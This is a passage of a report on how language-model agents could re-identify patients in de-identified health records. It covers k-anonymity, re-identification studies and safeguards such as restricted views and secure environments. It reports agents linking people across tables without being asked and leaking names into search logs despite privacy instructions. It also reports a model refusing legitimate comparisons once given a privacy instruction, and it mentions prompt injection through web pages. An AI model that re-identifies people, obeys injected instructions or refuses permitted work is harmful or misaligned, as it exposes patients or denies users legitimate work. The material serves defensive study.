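### Why the thresholds differ

Agencies that publish health statistics have long had rules about small counts. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, does not let researchers who use its data report any table cell with a value from 1 to 10, though they may report zeros. ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024) also bars them from publishing figures that would let a reader work out such a value.

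One of ResDAC's examples is a table of 2,690 patients who had a certain procedure. The number aged 85 or over is omitted, but the table includes the total and the other four age groups, which are 1,900, 400, 290 and 94. A reader can subtract these from the total to find that the hidden number is 6. The researcher has to hide a second cell or merge the two oldest groups.

An agent makes this kind of subtraction harder to prevent because the numbers can come from separate answers. If it reports 31 women on dialysis in one conversation and 30 women on dialysis without sepsis in another, it has disclosed that exactly one woman on dialysis had sepsis. A filter that checks each answer separately would allow both.

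Other bodies use different thresholds, partly because they also want to avoid publishing unreliable numbers. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) withholds cancer counts below 16, and its *Suppression of Rates and Counts* gives both confidentiality and statistical stability as reasons. A count of 16 has a standard error of about 4, a quarter of its size, so a rate based on fewer cases can vary widely by chance.

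Oregon's health authority has separate rules for privacy and reliability. Under the Office of Health Analytics' *Small Numbers Reporting Guidelines* (2024), staff withhold confidential figures about a group of fewer than 50 people to protect privacy. They also withhold counts below 5 as unreliable and attach a warning to counts from 5 to 11.

Rounding can also change which counts need to be hidden. OpenSAFELY, a secure platform for research on English patient records, used to hide counts of 5 or fewer and round the rest to the nearest 5, so a published 5 could only be a 6 or a 7. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* now requires researchers to hide counts of 7 or fewer before rounding.

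No calculation shows that 11 patients are safe and 10 are not. HHS sets no universal k and leaves the choice to the expert. The published thresholds were designed for tables of counts, so they suit an agent that answers questions such as how many patients started dialysis last year. A summary of one patient's history will often have a k of 1 however carefully it is worded, so the practical question is who may read it.

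### What k leaves out

A low k shows that a patient's record is distinctive, but an attacker still needs a name to identify the patient. According to HHS, linking a record to a person requires a distinctive record, a second source that contains names, and some way to relate the two. The invented woman's three creatinine readings are probably unique in the database, but hardly anyone outside the hospital knows them. Her age and admission dates are less distinctive but much easier to discover.

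An analyst should therefore decide which facts a likely attacker could know and compute k from those. If the calculation includes every laboratory value, nearly every patient has a k of 1, and the result no longer separates patients at high risk from the rest. A colleague, an insurer and a stranger with a search engine know different things, so the analyst may need several calculations. Zheng and colleagues similarly interpret a k of 1 to mean that someone who already knows about the person and the events, such as a close friend, could recognise the patient, not that anyone on the internet could.

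Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, add that attacks based on unique sequences of events work on only one patient at a time. They consider the risk very low when researchers keep de-identified notes in a secure environment. Their argument is weaker for an agent with open web access. Measuring how often an agent's searches succeed requires actual linkage tests, because k is only the number of patients a combined record could describe.

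A high k can also give false reassurance. Suppose an employer knows that an employee is a woman in her fifties who was admitted to hospital three times in fifteen months, and that ten patients fit this description. If all ten are on dialysis, the employer learns that she is on dialysis without identifying her record. Weatherhead and colleagues point to two stricter standards that address this. One, l-diversity, requires a variety of sensitive values within each group of matching patients. The other, t-closeness, requires the mix of values in each group to resemble that of the whole population. Oregon's rules address the simplest case, in which everyone in a group shares the sensitive value, by withholding confidential rates of 100%.

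### Unique in the database or in the population

A patient may be the only person in a database who fits a description that also fits people outside it. HHS gives the example of a dataset with one 25-year-old man from a region where five 25-year-old men live. Someone looking for a particular one of them would find one record, but it could belong to any of the five. An expert who has no figures for the region should assume, to be cautious, that the man in the dataset is the only one in the region.

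Some data holders argue that releasing only a sample of records protects patients. In a hypothetical case from Rocher and colleagues, an insurer publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers. An employer finds exactly one record that matches an employee's sex, birth date, ZIP code and breast cancer diagnosis. The insurer replies that the record could belong to one of the 99,000 customers it left out.

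Rocher and colleagues tested that defence with a statistical model that learns from a sample how common each attribute is and how the attributes are related, then estimates how likely a given record is to be unique in the full population. When the model put that likelihood above 95%, it was wrong less than 7% of the time on average. They also applied it to Sweeney's match of the governor of Massachusetts by ZIP code, birth date and sex, and found a 77% chance that the match was correct. If the medical records had also included his number of children, the chance would have been 99.8%. Sampling leaves some doubt about a match, but a few extra facts can remove most of it, and an agent is good at finding them.

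The doubt is also much smaller if the attacker knows that the patient is in the data. In simulated studies by Cohen and colleagues, the median success rate was 0.9% when the attacker looked for a random patient of the Paris hospitals, who might not be in the dataset, and 99% when the attacker knew that the patient was included. The hospital and the years that MIMIC-IV covers are publicly known, so a neighbour who remembers that a woman was in intensive care there in those years has good reason to think that her record is in the database.

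For the same reason, a risk measured in a small dataset does not apply to a large one. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) describes a method that correctly identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000. The paper's model predicts that this would fall to about 21% in a group of 10,000. In the 100-patient MIMIC demonstration set, almost any diagnosis combined with age and sex will single someone out, so a k computed there is of little use for judging the full database.

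### Patients with rare diseases

A database can have a high average k while some of its patients have almost no protection. European law treats a disease as rare if it affects no more than 1 person in 2,000. In the hospital of 200,000, about 100 patients would have a disease at that limit, and sex and age decade would narrow them to 5. Only about 2 would have a disease that affects 1 person in 100,000, even before narrowing by sex or age. This is why k fell below 5 after only four steps when Weatherhead and colleagues revealed the rarest facts first. They note that for a child with maple syrup urine disease, an inherited disorder of metabolism, the diagnosis alone can reduce k to 1.

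A patient with a common disease can still have a rare combination of characteristics. Weatherhead and colleagues describe a young adult with an inherited BRCA1 mutation, a particular subtype of breast cancer and an unusual chemotherapy regimen. Few hospitals would have ten such patients. Age can also affect how many patients are unique. In the Paris records, uniqueness was 29% above average among patients aged 90 or over and 54% below average among children under 15.

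A larger database protects these patients less than it protects others, because the number of people with the disease limits how many could match a record. *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* makes this point about a collection of brain scans from people with tumours. An attacker can limit the search to people known to have a brain tumour.

Deleting every record with a low k would protect these patients, but it would also remove them from the research, and their diseases are often those with the least evidence. Restricting access can protect them while keeping their records available to researchers. *Safety and feasibility of oral zinc for patients with GNAO1-related disorders*, a German trial in a very rare genetic disorder, does not post its de-identified data publicly because someone might still recognise the children and young adults who took part. Researchers can obtain the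 data if an independent committee approves their proposal and they sign an access agreement.

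## Testing whether a record can be traced to a named person

Researchers run re-identification tests to measure how often an attacker could identify the person in a distinctive record. They usually take records of people whose identities they know, hide the identities, and count how often a person or program recovers the correct identity. Published success rates range from a fraction of 1% to 99%, largely because researchers set up their tests so differently.

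### How a test works

The tester starts with a de-identified record and some outside information, such as a hospital's patient list, a few facts a colleague might remember, or the open web. If a list is certain to include the patient, the tester only has to pick the best match. The open web provides no such list and may contain nothing about the patient.

Researchers also define success differently. Some count a correct guess at a hidden detail, such as the patient's neighbourhood, which can help to identify someone but is not re-identification. Others require the right person to rank first among the candidates, or require a name supported by evidence.

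A success rate means little without a baseline. In a pool of 1,000 people, a random guess is right 0.1% of the time, so a method that succeeds 1% of the time is ten times better than chance. Running the same attack on the original records also helps, because if it fails there too, its failure on the de-identified records is not evidence that de-identification protects patients.

The outside information available to an attacker can matter more than the method of attack. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, had a small language model fill in the names, places and dates that annotators had masked in 127 European court judgments. The model restored about 15% of the masked items exactly when it could consult general background documents, and 57% when those documents included the original judgments.

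*How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office, sets aside purely hypothetical risks and recommends starting with a "motivated intruder" test, which imagines someone trying to identify a person from the data. According to the law firm Boyes Turner, the intruder is reasonably competent, has resources such as the internet, and will question people who know the individual. An intruder who uses a language-model agent can do more research at little cost.

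After matching the governor of Massachusetts to his medical records, Latanya Sweeney tried the same idea on less prominent people, using Washington State hospital discharge data that contained no names or addresses. News reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients (43%) to a single record each, according to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026). This rate applies only to patients whose names had appeared in the news.

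### From a scrubbed note to a patient list

In one of the largest tests on real clinical notes, Jiang and colleagues collected 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and removed identifiers with a standard program called Philter. They then trained a language model to predict six facts about each patient or note: sex, borough, type of insurance, whether local income was above or below the median, and the year and month of the note. These were rough substitutes for sex, birth date and ZIP code, which together single out about 87% of Americans.

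The researchers tested the model on notes from patients it had not seen in training. For each note, they used the model's predictions to narrow down a patient database and assumed that the attacker would pick one of the k remaining patients at random. The attacker therefore had a 1 in k chance of success if the right patient was still in the group, and none if a wrong prediction had excluded her.

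The attacker could also keep several likely values for a fact, such as two boroughs instead of one. This made the group more likely to include the right patient, but also larger. Jiang and colleagues tried every combination, and the best one identified the right patient 0.34% of the time. An attacker who always guessed the most common value for each fact would succeed at most 0.0091% of the time.

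They also measured how well a model could predict the borough from different versions of the notes. They used AUC, which is 50 for random guessing and 100 for perfect prediction.

| Information given to the model | AUC for borough |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 58.6 |
| De-identified note | 78.4 |
| Identified note | 82.8 |

The small gap between the last two rows shows that Philter does little to hide a patient's borough. Jiang and colleagues conclude from it that most of the re-identification risk comes from content that Safe Harbor leaves in place, but the gap is not enough to establish this. A patient's name identifies her at once but may reveal little about which borough she lives in, so the gap does not show how much harder she is to identify once her name is removed.

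The 0.34% figure could be too high for a real attacker, because Jiang and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the complete patient registry and notes from the same hospital to train on, which few outsiders would have. It could also be too low, because their model, a version of BERT with 110 million parameters, was very small by current standards and predicted only six coarse facts. The attacker ignored everything else in the note when choosing among the remaining patients, and the researchers did not test an agent with web search.

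They also apply the 0.34% rate to the 278 million Americans who live in cities and estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed. To reach that number, an attacker would need a similar registry for every hospital. With a single national list, far more people would match each set of predictions, and picking one of them at random would almost always give the wrong person.

An earlier test found a rate higher than 0.34%. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) used a large language model to work out which patient a redacted note described. The model still re-identified 9% of the notes redacted by the most effective de-identification tool they compared.

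### Film ratings and search histories

Netflix published its subscribers' film ratings without their names. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that someone who knew a few of a subscriber's ratings could often find that person's full record. Their method needed a carefully designed scoring formula. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues gave language-model agents the same task with only general instructions in plain English.

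Each agent received the anonymous records of 1,000 subscribers and between two and eight ratings from one of them. To imitate imperfect memory, the researchers changed about half of the ratings by one star and moved the dates by up to 21 days. The agents could run code but not search the web. The table shows how often each method found the right record. The older method's result is a range because the researchers ran it with two tolerances for date errors.

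| Ratings known | Older method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

GPT-5 was clearly better than the older method only when just two ratings were available. With more ratings, both models and the older method did well, and the main change was that the attack no longer needed an expert to design it. Both models are old by the standards of December 2026, so a current agent might do better with two ratings.

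Film ratings have a similar structure to a longitudinal patient record, since both consist of dated events under one person's code. A colleague who roughly remembers when the invented patient 9000001 was away from work has much the same kind of information as someone who roughly remembers when a friend rated two films.

The 79% figure does not apply to MIMIC-IV, because that database covers hundreds of times as many people as the Netflix pool. Hospital histories can also be more alike than lists of films, since many older patients come in with pneumonia or heart failure. And because MIMIC-IV's dates are shifted, an attacker could compare only the intervals between them.

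Ko and colleagues also tried a harder task with no list of candidates. In 2006, the internet company AOL released its users' search histories under code numbers. The researchers chose 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests, and gave them to an agent with web access. The agent named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence.

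The researchers picked promising search histories, so the success rate of 10 out of 40 doesn't apply to search histories in general. In one case, an agent identified a person by combining their profession, some local institutions and a few places they often went. Clinical notes contain such details too, because doctors write down a patient's job, family and home life when these affect care. Once an agent had named an AOL user, that person's searches about illness or money trouble were linked to their name, as every diagnosis in a patient's record would be if an agent named the patient.

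### Linking people without being asked

An agent may identify someone even when its user only wanted a statistical analysis. Ko and colleagues built a set of tests called InferLink to measure this. Each test has two invented tables of ten people, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five columns, two of which contain rare and therefore revealing values. In one example, the user asks whether customers who write more product reviews also spend more. The researchers counted a linkage whenever the agent picked out the person in both tables.

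The researchers made 60 pairs of tables and varied only the request. The table below gives averages for an ordinary analysis, a request to find someone who appears in both tables in a pair, and the ordinary analysis with an added instruction to protect privacy.

| Model | Ordinary analysis | Asked to find a match | Ordinary analysis with privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 77% | 92% | 7% |
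| o4-mini | 40% | 48% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 85% | 0% |

The researchers designed every task to need both tables, which invites an agent to join them. Even so, GPT-5 completed 87% of the ordinary tasks while linking someone in only 13%, so an agent could usually do the work without identifying anyone.

The privacy instruction lowered the share of completed tasks by 5 to 10 percentage points on ordinary analyses. When the user asked about a particular named customer, Claude 4.5's completion rate fell from 99% to 45%, because it also began to refuse legitimate comparisons.

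The same thing could happen in a hospital if a manager gave an agent a file of de-identified patient records and a file of named staff absences, and asked whether kidney disease leads to more sick leave. The agent might find that one employee's absences were spaced at the same intervals as patient 9000001's hospital stays. It could then put the employee's name in its answer, or leave it in a working file that the manager can open.

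InferLink's rates are probably higher than they would be for files of realistic size. With ten people in each table and one true match, an agent has few chances to confuse similar people. In a hospital with thousands of kidney patients, it would find many near matches, and some of its links would be wrong.

### Agents that search the web

Researchers who test re-identification on the open web often don't know the correct matches. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested agents on 1,250 anonymised interviews about work, which Anthropic had published. The agents produced 43 matches that passed several rounds of checking, or 3.4% of the interviews. Without a list of the real participants, Wen and Li could not tell how many matches were wrong or how many people the agents had missed.

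The researchers wrote 822 artificial interviews, each based on public information about a real person who had used their own name on Reddit. The five best of 15 model set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of these people. None of the interviews was medical. Everyone in the test also had a public profile, whereas many hospital patients have very little information about them online, so these figures don't apply to the general population.

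The hard part for the agents was finding a page about the person. When the right person appeared anywhere in the search results, the agents gave the correct name 91% of the time. Whether they could identify patient 9000001 would therefore depend largely on whether someone, such as her sister, had written publicly about her illness.

With web search switched off, three models that anyone can download still named 15% to 28% of the people from what the models had learned in training. The risk should be lower for most patients, who are not well known enough for a model to have learned much about them, but a politician or an athlete could be identified even by a model running on a computer with no internet connection.

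Wen and Li also looked at cases where the right person was in the search results but the agent chose another answer. In 82% of them, it named a specific wrong person. With medical records, such an error could attach patient 9000001's diagnoses to a neighbour with no kidney disease. A test that reports only correct identifications leaves out this harm.

Among the six strongest set-ups with web search, 89% to 97% of the names that the model marked as high-confidence were correct. An attacker with thousands of records could therefore keep only the high-confidence names and have a reliable list to act on, even if the overall success rate was low.

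Masking names and places helped only a little. Wen and Li ran a common masking program on 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the speaker. The average success rate fell from 75% to 62%, and at least one model still identified the speaker in 85% of the interviews. The remaining clues were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's role combined with a project and a time period.

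An instruction not to identify anyone worked better and brought the average down to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where an agent withheld the name, the name had already come up in its searches. Anyone who tests a hospital's agent should read its search log as well as its final answer.

### What de-identification software misses

These attacks can work even on a record with no names left in it, and real notes often still contain identifiers. Palacios and colleagues studied 100 notes from the children's cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital, in which trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers, most of them dates. The best-performing language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, removed 96% of the identifiers. TiDE, a program developed at Stanford, removed 76%, although the researchers had switched off the list of real patient details it normally uses.

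Sonnet missed 211 identifiers, 61 of which were specific to the hospital. These included 38 abbreviations for institutions, such as "TCH", and 15 names of buildings or facilities. The model also missed some staff pager numbers. A model given only the general HIPAA categories cannot recognise "TCH" as a hospital. When the researchers described these local categories in the instructions, the model caught 48 of the 61. They wrote the new instructions after studying errors in the same notes, so the improvement may be smaller on other notes.

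The annotators had missed identifiers too. Across all the notes, the language models removed 414 items that no annotator had marked, and these had counted as mistakes. An expert reviewed 49 of them and found that all were real identifiers. The researchers then corrected the annotations in the ten notes with the most disagreement, and the share of identifiers in those notes that Sonnet caught with the original instructions fell from 97% to 85%. The ten notes were not typical, but the result shows that software can score well partly because the annotators missed the same identifiers.

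If de-identification misses a hospital's name in a record from a 200-hospital database, the name could cut the number of possible patients to a small fraction. In MIMIC-IV the name adds nothing, because the hospital that supplied the records is already publicly known.

Even software that detects nearly all identifiers is likely to miss some when a patient has many notes. The Texas notes contained about 53 identifiers each. If software caught 99% of identifiers and its misses were independent, the chance that it missed at least one in a given note would be 1 − 0.99⁵³, or about 41%. For a patient with ten such notes, the chance would be above 99%. Many of the missed identifiers would be harmless, such as a stray date or a doctor's first name, but an agent that reads all ten notes can combine the ones that remain.

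Hospitals also can't assume that every language model de-identifies records well. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* compared nine systems on 3,650 records from a UK hospital group. The best, a Microsoft service, performed almost as well as clinicians. Smaller language models often removed too much or invented text, and the invented text could mislead any agent that later reads the patient's notes.

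### Why some researchers consider the risk very low

Ford and colleagues, who reviewed the risk from clinical free text in the UK, reach a much more reassuring conclusion. They estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities: that the software misses an identifier, that an attacker recognises it as real, and that the attacker can get access to the data. The best software misses 1% to 3% of identifiers. They put the other two probabilities close to zero, so their estimate of the overall risk is also close to zero.

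They consider recognition unlikely because some software replaces each name it finds with an invented one. A reader who sees "Maria Lopez" cannot tell whether the name is invented or a real one that the software missed. *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (2026) points out that this protects patients only if the invented details look just like real ones. A missed name would stand out in MIMIC-IV, which replaces names with underscores.

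The multiplication also covers only missed identifiers. Ford and colleagues describe two other ways to identify a patient, which are to recognise a unique sequence of events or to reverse the code that replaced the patient's hospital number. They say that nobody can calculate the risk from event sequences in free text, because the facts differ from one document to the next. They also cite work on discharge summaries in Edinburgh which found that linking several records from one patient makes that patient easier to identify, and an agent links records in this way when it builds a longitudinal record.

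For these other routes, Ford and colleagues base their reassurance on the secure environment, where approved researchers work under supervision and cannot bring in outside data. They and Jiang and colleagues can both be right, because Jiang and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had both the notes and a patient list, which this environment is designed to prevent. Open web access would weaken that safeguard.

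Ford and colleagues also point to the lack of known victims. A review they cite found only six published attacks on health data, none involving clinical text. The one attack on data that met a recognised de-identification standard had a success rate of 0.013%. Ford and colleagues also found no reports of anyone being identified from MIMIC-III. These findings are evidence that attacks have been rare, but they are weaker evidence about the future, because agents have made attacks easier. An insurer or employer who quietly identified a patient would also have no reason to publish the fact.

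In *The Text Beside the Image*, a German team (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026) tested software that combined 13 detection programs and replaced anything that at least one of them flagged. In 400 discharge letters from heart patients, it missed only one of 2,800 mentions of a person, but it also flagged about 13% of the other words. Counting all the types of identifier it was supposed to replace, 9.5% of the letters and 13.3% of the patients still had at least one left.

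The team then tried to link documents about the same person by comparing the words around each name. On a collection of company emails, this method ranked the right person first 72% of the time before the names were replaced and 0.9% of the time afterwards, or 3.9% if the attacker could train on labelled examples. In a newsletter article with the same title, Maier (2026) concludes that with enough detectors, pseudonymising clinical free text "has become very safe".

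The evidence for that comes mainly from the emails. On the discharge letters, the attack succeeded only 2.7% of the time even without protection, so protection could lower the rate only slightly. More than half of the patients appeared in only one letter, so there was no other letter to compare it with. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the near-zero results for the letters "describe the corpus more than the protection". The names in the letters were also artificial, because the researchers had to insert them into already de-identified text.

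Their results are good evidence that software can remove almost every name, but weak evidence that nobody can trace the patients, because none of the attacks used web search or matched a patient's history to outside events. The researchers also left all dates unchanged and note that a real release would need to shift them.

### Testing a hospital's own agent

None of these tests gave a web-searching agent a real patient's full history and counted how often it found the right name. The contract for MIMIC-IV prohibits such a test, and with other records the searches themselves could expose patients.

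A hospital can run a safer test on its own records, as Jiang and colleagues did with approval from an ethics board. It knows who the patients are, so it can tell right answers from wrong ones. The agent should have the same tools as in normal use, but the hospital can replace the live web with a stored collection of pages, or limit searches to volunteers who have agreed to them. The test should also include some patients who do not appear in the outside material, because any name the agent gives for one of them is a false identification.

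The number of patients tested limits what the hospital can conclude. If the agent identifies none of 100 randomly chosen patients, the true identification rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the hospital would need to test about 3,000 patients without the agent identifying any of them. The hospital needs a separate result for patients with rare diseases.

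The hospital should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or its tools. GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42% of the speakers using web search and the unmasked text of the 143 interviews that Wen and Li used to study masking. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95% from the same text.

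## Limiting what the agent can see, keep and send

A hospital can depend less on de-identification if it also restricts the agent. It can control which data the agent reads, whether the agent searches the web, where the model runs, what the agent stores and what it may release. Most of these restrictions make the agent less useful.

### Rows, columns and notes

The simplest safeguard is to give the agent less to read. A database can give each user a view, which is a restricted version containing only certain patients and columns. A doctor's agent might see only the patients that doctor is treating, and an agent for a kidney study might see diagnoses and creatinine results but not race or marital status. A view limits which facts the agent can combine and how much it can leak if something goes wrong.

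*FAIR by design (TRACE)* describes a research platform that limits each extract to fields the data owner has approved. DataSHIELD, open-source software for analysing health data without moving them, shows each researcher only the variables in their approved application (Avraam, Wilson and colleagues, *DataSHIELD*, 2025). The database should enforce such limits, because an agent might not follow an instruction in its prompt.

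It is hard to know in advance what the agent will need. The only evidence that the invented patient 9000001 had dialysis is one line in a discharge summary. An agent without access to notes would report her rising creatinine and miss the dialysis. Hiding her admission dates would conceal the intervals between her stays, but the agent could no longer tell whether her kidneys got worse over months or years.

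A hospital can compromise by having a separate program read the notes and fill in a column for dialysis. Ford and colleagues observe that most researchers who request clinical text want to turn it into data for statistical analysis, and that people rarely need to see the text once the extraction software has been validated. With only this column, the agent would never read about the patient's job or family, but it would also miss that she started dialysis "for high potassium", which could help a specialist judge whether she will need it permanently.

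### Web access

Web search exposes an agent to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a page or message that the agent will read. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports experts' concern that an outsider could use prompt injection to make a doctor's agent look up sensitive information and move between clinical systems.

Switching off web search closes this route and stops the agent from matching records to live pages or leaking details through search terms. It does not remove what the model learned about people in training, and malicious instructions could still arrive in a document or an email. The agent also loses access to new drug warnings and treatment guidelines. A hospital can restore much of that by storing approved references on its own system, or it can use a second agent that searches the web but has no access to charts and receives only general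 questions.

### Where the model runs

If the model runs on the hospital's own computers, the hospital doesn't have to send patient data to a model provider. If a provider hosts the model, the hospital depends on the provider's security and on its promises about who can read the data and how long the provider keeps them. Some data agreements, including PhysioNet's, rule out certain services. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* bars researchers from exposing individual participants' data to publicly available generative models, even inadvertently, for example by posting the data on GitHub.

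With confidential computing, a hospital can run an agent in the cloud on hardware that isolates the program's memory while it runs, so that the cloud company's staff and other customers cannot read it. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a platform that isolates agents, models and user data in this way and checks the agents' actions against written policies. Isolation does not prevent an agent with permission to read a chart from putting too much of it in an answer, so the hospital still has to control the agent's permissions and outputs.

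### Secure data environments and the Five Safes

Researchers often work in a secure data environment, also known as a trusted research environment. They log in to a controlled computer system and analyse the data there instead of receiving a copy. *Five safes task execution service* explains that the environment's staff review results and release only those that do not disclose information about individuals. European law will require secondary uses of health data to take place in secure processing environments, which follow the same principle.

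Many of these environments use the Five Safes framework, which divides the decision to grant access into five questions. The table applies them to an agent that studies dialysis.

| Part of the framework | Question | Possible answer for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | An ethics board has approved the study, including the use of an agent |
| Safe people | Can the users be trusted? | The researchers have completed training and signed an agreement |
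| Safe settings | Does the system prevent unauthorised use? | The model runs inside the environment and has no web access |
| Safe data | Could the data themselves identify someone? | Codes replace names, and the agent has only the columns it needs |
| Safe outputs | Could the results identify someone? | Staff check every table before it leaves |

The "safe people" part of the Five Safes framework is hard to apply to agents. Training and the threat of sanctions influence researchers, but a model does not sign a contract, so the other four parts have to provide more of the protection.

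Such limits can also make agents impossible to use. UK LLC (2026), which runs a trusted research environment for long-term studies of British volunteers, never lets researchers take a model out or bring in pre-trained models or their weights, so they cannot install a language-model agent there. UK LLC describes the policy as cautious and expects to broaden what it permits.

The ban on exporting models addresses a real but poorly measured risk. *Identifying patient-level data risks in trusted research environments* used synthetic data to show how code or machine-learning outputs could unintentionally carry individual records out of these environments. A literature search for the study returned 287 results, only one of which directly addressed data leaving them. Agents write a lot of code, and a script that excludes patient 9000001 by number and gives the reason in a comment discloses part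 of that patient's record. Reviewers should therefore read code as carefully as tables.

### PrivMeSA: a local model that consults remote ones

The models that a hospital can run itself are usually less accurate than the best hosted ones. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues described PrivMeSA, a system they built to recover some of the lost accuracy. A small local model reads the chart and can consult a stronger remote model. The local model is trained to decide what to withhold from the remote one.

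The researchers replayed visits from MIMIC-IV's emergency department records. For each visit, the local model had to predict whether the patient went home, which main diagnosis the department recorded and, for admitted patients, whether the hospital recorded a procedure. It could consult three remote specialists, each a separate copy of GPT-5.6-Luna that could not see the chart. One interpreted test results, another advised on diagnosis and the third on whether to admit the patient.

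A specialist could ask for one more fact before answering. The researchers instructed two of the specialists to ask about personal matters, such as the patient's employer or who was at home to help. MIMIC contains no such identifying details, so the researchers gave every patient an invented name, job, employer, address and next of kin.

Another language model then acted as the attacker. It read all the messages sent during a visit and extracted the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and similar facts. The researchers counted how many of the 205,504 patients in the full emergency registry matched these facts, which gave k for that visit. For a patient with several visits, they counted the people who matched the facts from every visit.

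During training, the local model received a score after each visit:

reward = share of predictions correct + 0.5 × share of personal details withheld + 0.4 × anonymity

The anonymity score is based on log k ÷ log 205,504, where k is the number of patients who fit the facts. It is 0 if the facts fit one patient, about 0.5 if they fit 453 and 1 if they fit everyone. A rise in k from 10 to 100 raises the score as much as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000. Half of the score covers all the messages together, in case the specialists pool what they know, and the other half covers the specialist with the most identifying information. The model attempted each case eight times, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average for that case.

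Wang and colleagues compared PrivMeSA with two other systems. In "delegation", the untrained local model was instructed to protect privacy when it consulted the same specialists. In PAPILLON, an earlier method, the local model rewrote each message to remove private details. The test covered 453 visits by 100 patients, who had 3 to 10 visits each.

| Local model | System | Mean accuracy | Visits with a personal detail disclosed | Visits with k of 10 or less | Patients with k of 10 or less after linking visits |
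|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | Delegation | 56.4% | 94.3% | 48% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 12B | PAPILLON | 52.6% | 21.2% | 1% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | PrivMeSA | 59.2% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | Delegation | 42.5% | 98.0% | 74% | 99% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | PAPILLON | 42.0% | 79.9% | 42% | 91% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | PrivMeSA | 58.3% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

With Gemma, the median k under PrivMeSA was 7,916 for a single visit and 3,588 after linking, compared with 12 and 1 under delegation. The delegation results show why it is risky for a hospital to rely on a prompt for privacy. The prompt explicitly instructed the model not to reveal a patient's job, employer, address or relatives, but the model usually revealed them when a specialist asked.

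The full PrivMeSA system depended on training to protect personal details. With an untrained model, it still disclosed a personal detail in 90% of visits. A model trained with specialists who never asked personal questions disclosed one in 81% of visits once the specialists began to ask them. A hospital would therefore have to train and test its local model on the kinds of questions that the remote model actually sends.

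The privacy terms in the reward did not appear to reduce accuracy. In a shorter experiment, models trained with and without them both got about 50% of predictions right, but those trained with the terms disclosed a personal detail in 6.6% of visits, compared with 40.1% for those trained without.

Rewarding anonymity across a patient's linked visits protected returning patients less than rewarding it for each visit separately. It left 96% of patients with a k of 10 or less, compared with 61% under the separate reward. The untrained model disclosed so much that the linked k was nearly always 1, so all eight attempts received almost the same score and the model had nothing to learn from. With the separate reward, any improvement raised the score, and vaguer descriptions of single visits also made the linked visits harder to match.

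These results are the best evidence so far that a local model can learn to consult a remote one discreetly, but the reported k is probably too high. The attacker ignored age ranges, which PrivMeSA was instructed to use in place of exact ages. In one test visit, PrivMeSA described an 81-year-old woman only as an older adult, but the researchers included patients of every age when they counted 22,799 matches. If an age range ruled out nine patients in ten, the median linked k would fall from 3,588 to about 360. The attacker also ignored test results and medications, although the specialists could receive them.

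The researchers excluded visits in which the attacker got a fact wrong, so a more careful attacker might do better. The test covered only 100 patients from one hospital, so the true rate could still be about 3% despite the result of 0%. However, the test assumed that the attacker had the full registry, which few outsiders would.

PrivMeSA's accuracy should also be compared with that of a model working alone, which is a better baseline than delegation. When Wang and colleagues trained Gemma only on accuracy and did not let it consult anyone, it reached 56.2%, about the same as delegation. Consultation added only 3 percentage points to the mean, though it raised accuracy on diagnosis from 30.5% to 38.0%. GPT-5.6-Luna reached 62.3% with the full chart. A hospital could reasonably decide that the extra accuracy does not justify sending anything out. The tasks were to predict what the hospital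 recorded, so even a perfect score would not show that the recorded diagnoses were right.

### Memory between patients

Agents can save notes, which creates another copy of patient information outside the chart. An agent that remembers one patient might mention her when a doctor asks about someone similar. The safest policy is to erase the memory after each patient, but the agent then has to work everything out again.

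PrivMeSA keeps general lessons instead. After a consultation, a local model rewrites the specialist's reply as a lesson that leaves out the patient's exact details. For example, a lesson might give the code for uncomplicated influenza when the strain is unidentified. Before sending out a new question, the agent checks whether a stored lesson already answers it. Starting with an empty memory, the agent accumulated 1,062 lessons over 897 test visits. It sent 5.98 messages per visit, compared with 7.02 for the same agent without a memory, and its accuracy was equal or slightly higher.

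Wang and colleagues measured only what the outgoing messages revealed, so their results do not show that the lessons are anonymous. A lesson about a disease that the hospital has seen in only one child still points to that child. The hospital should check new lessons before it shares them between departments, and hold back those based on very few patients.

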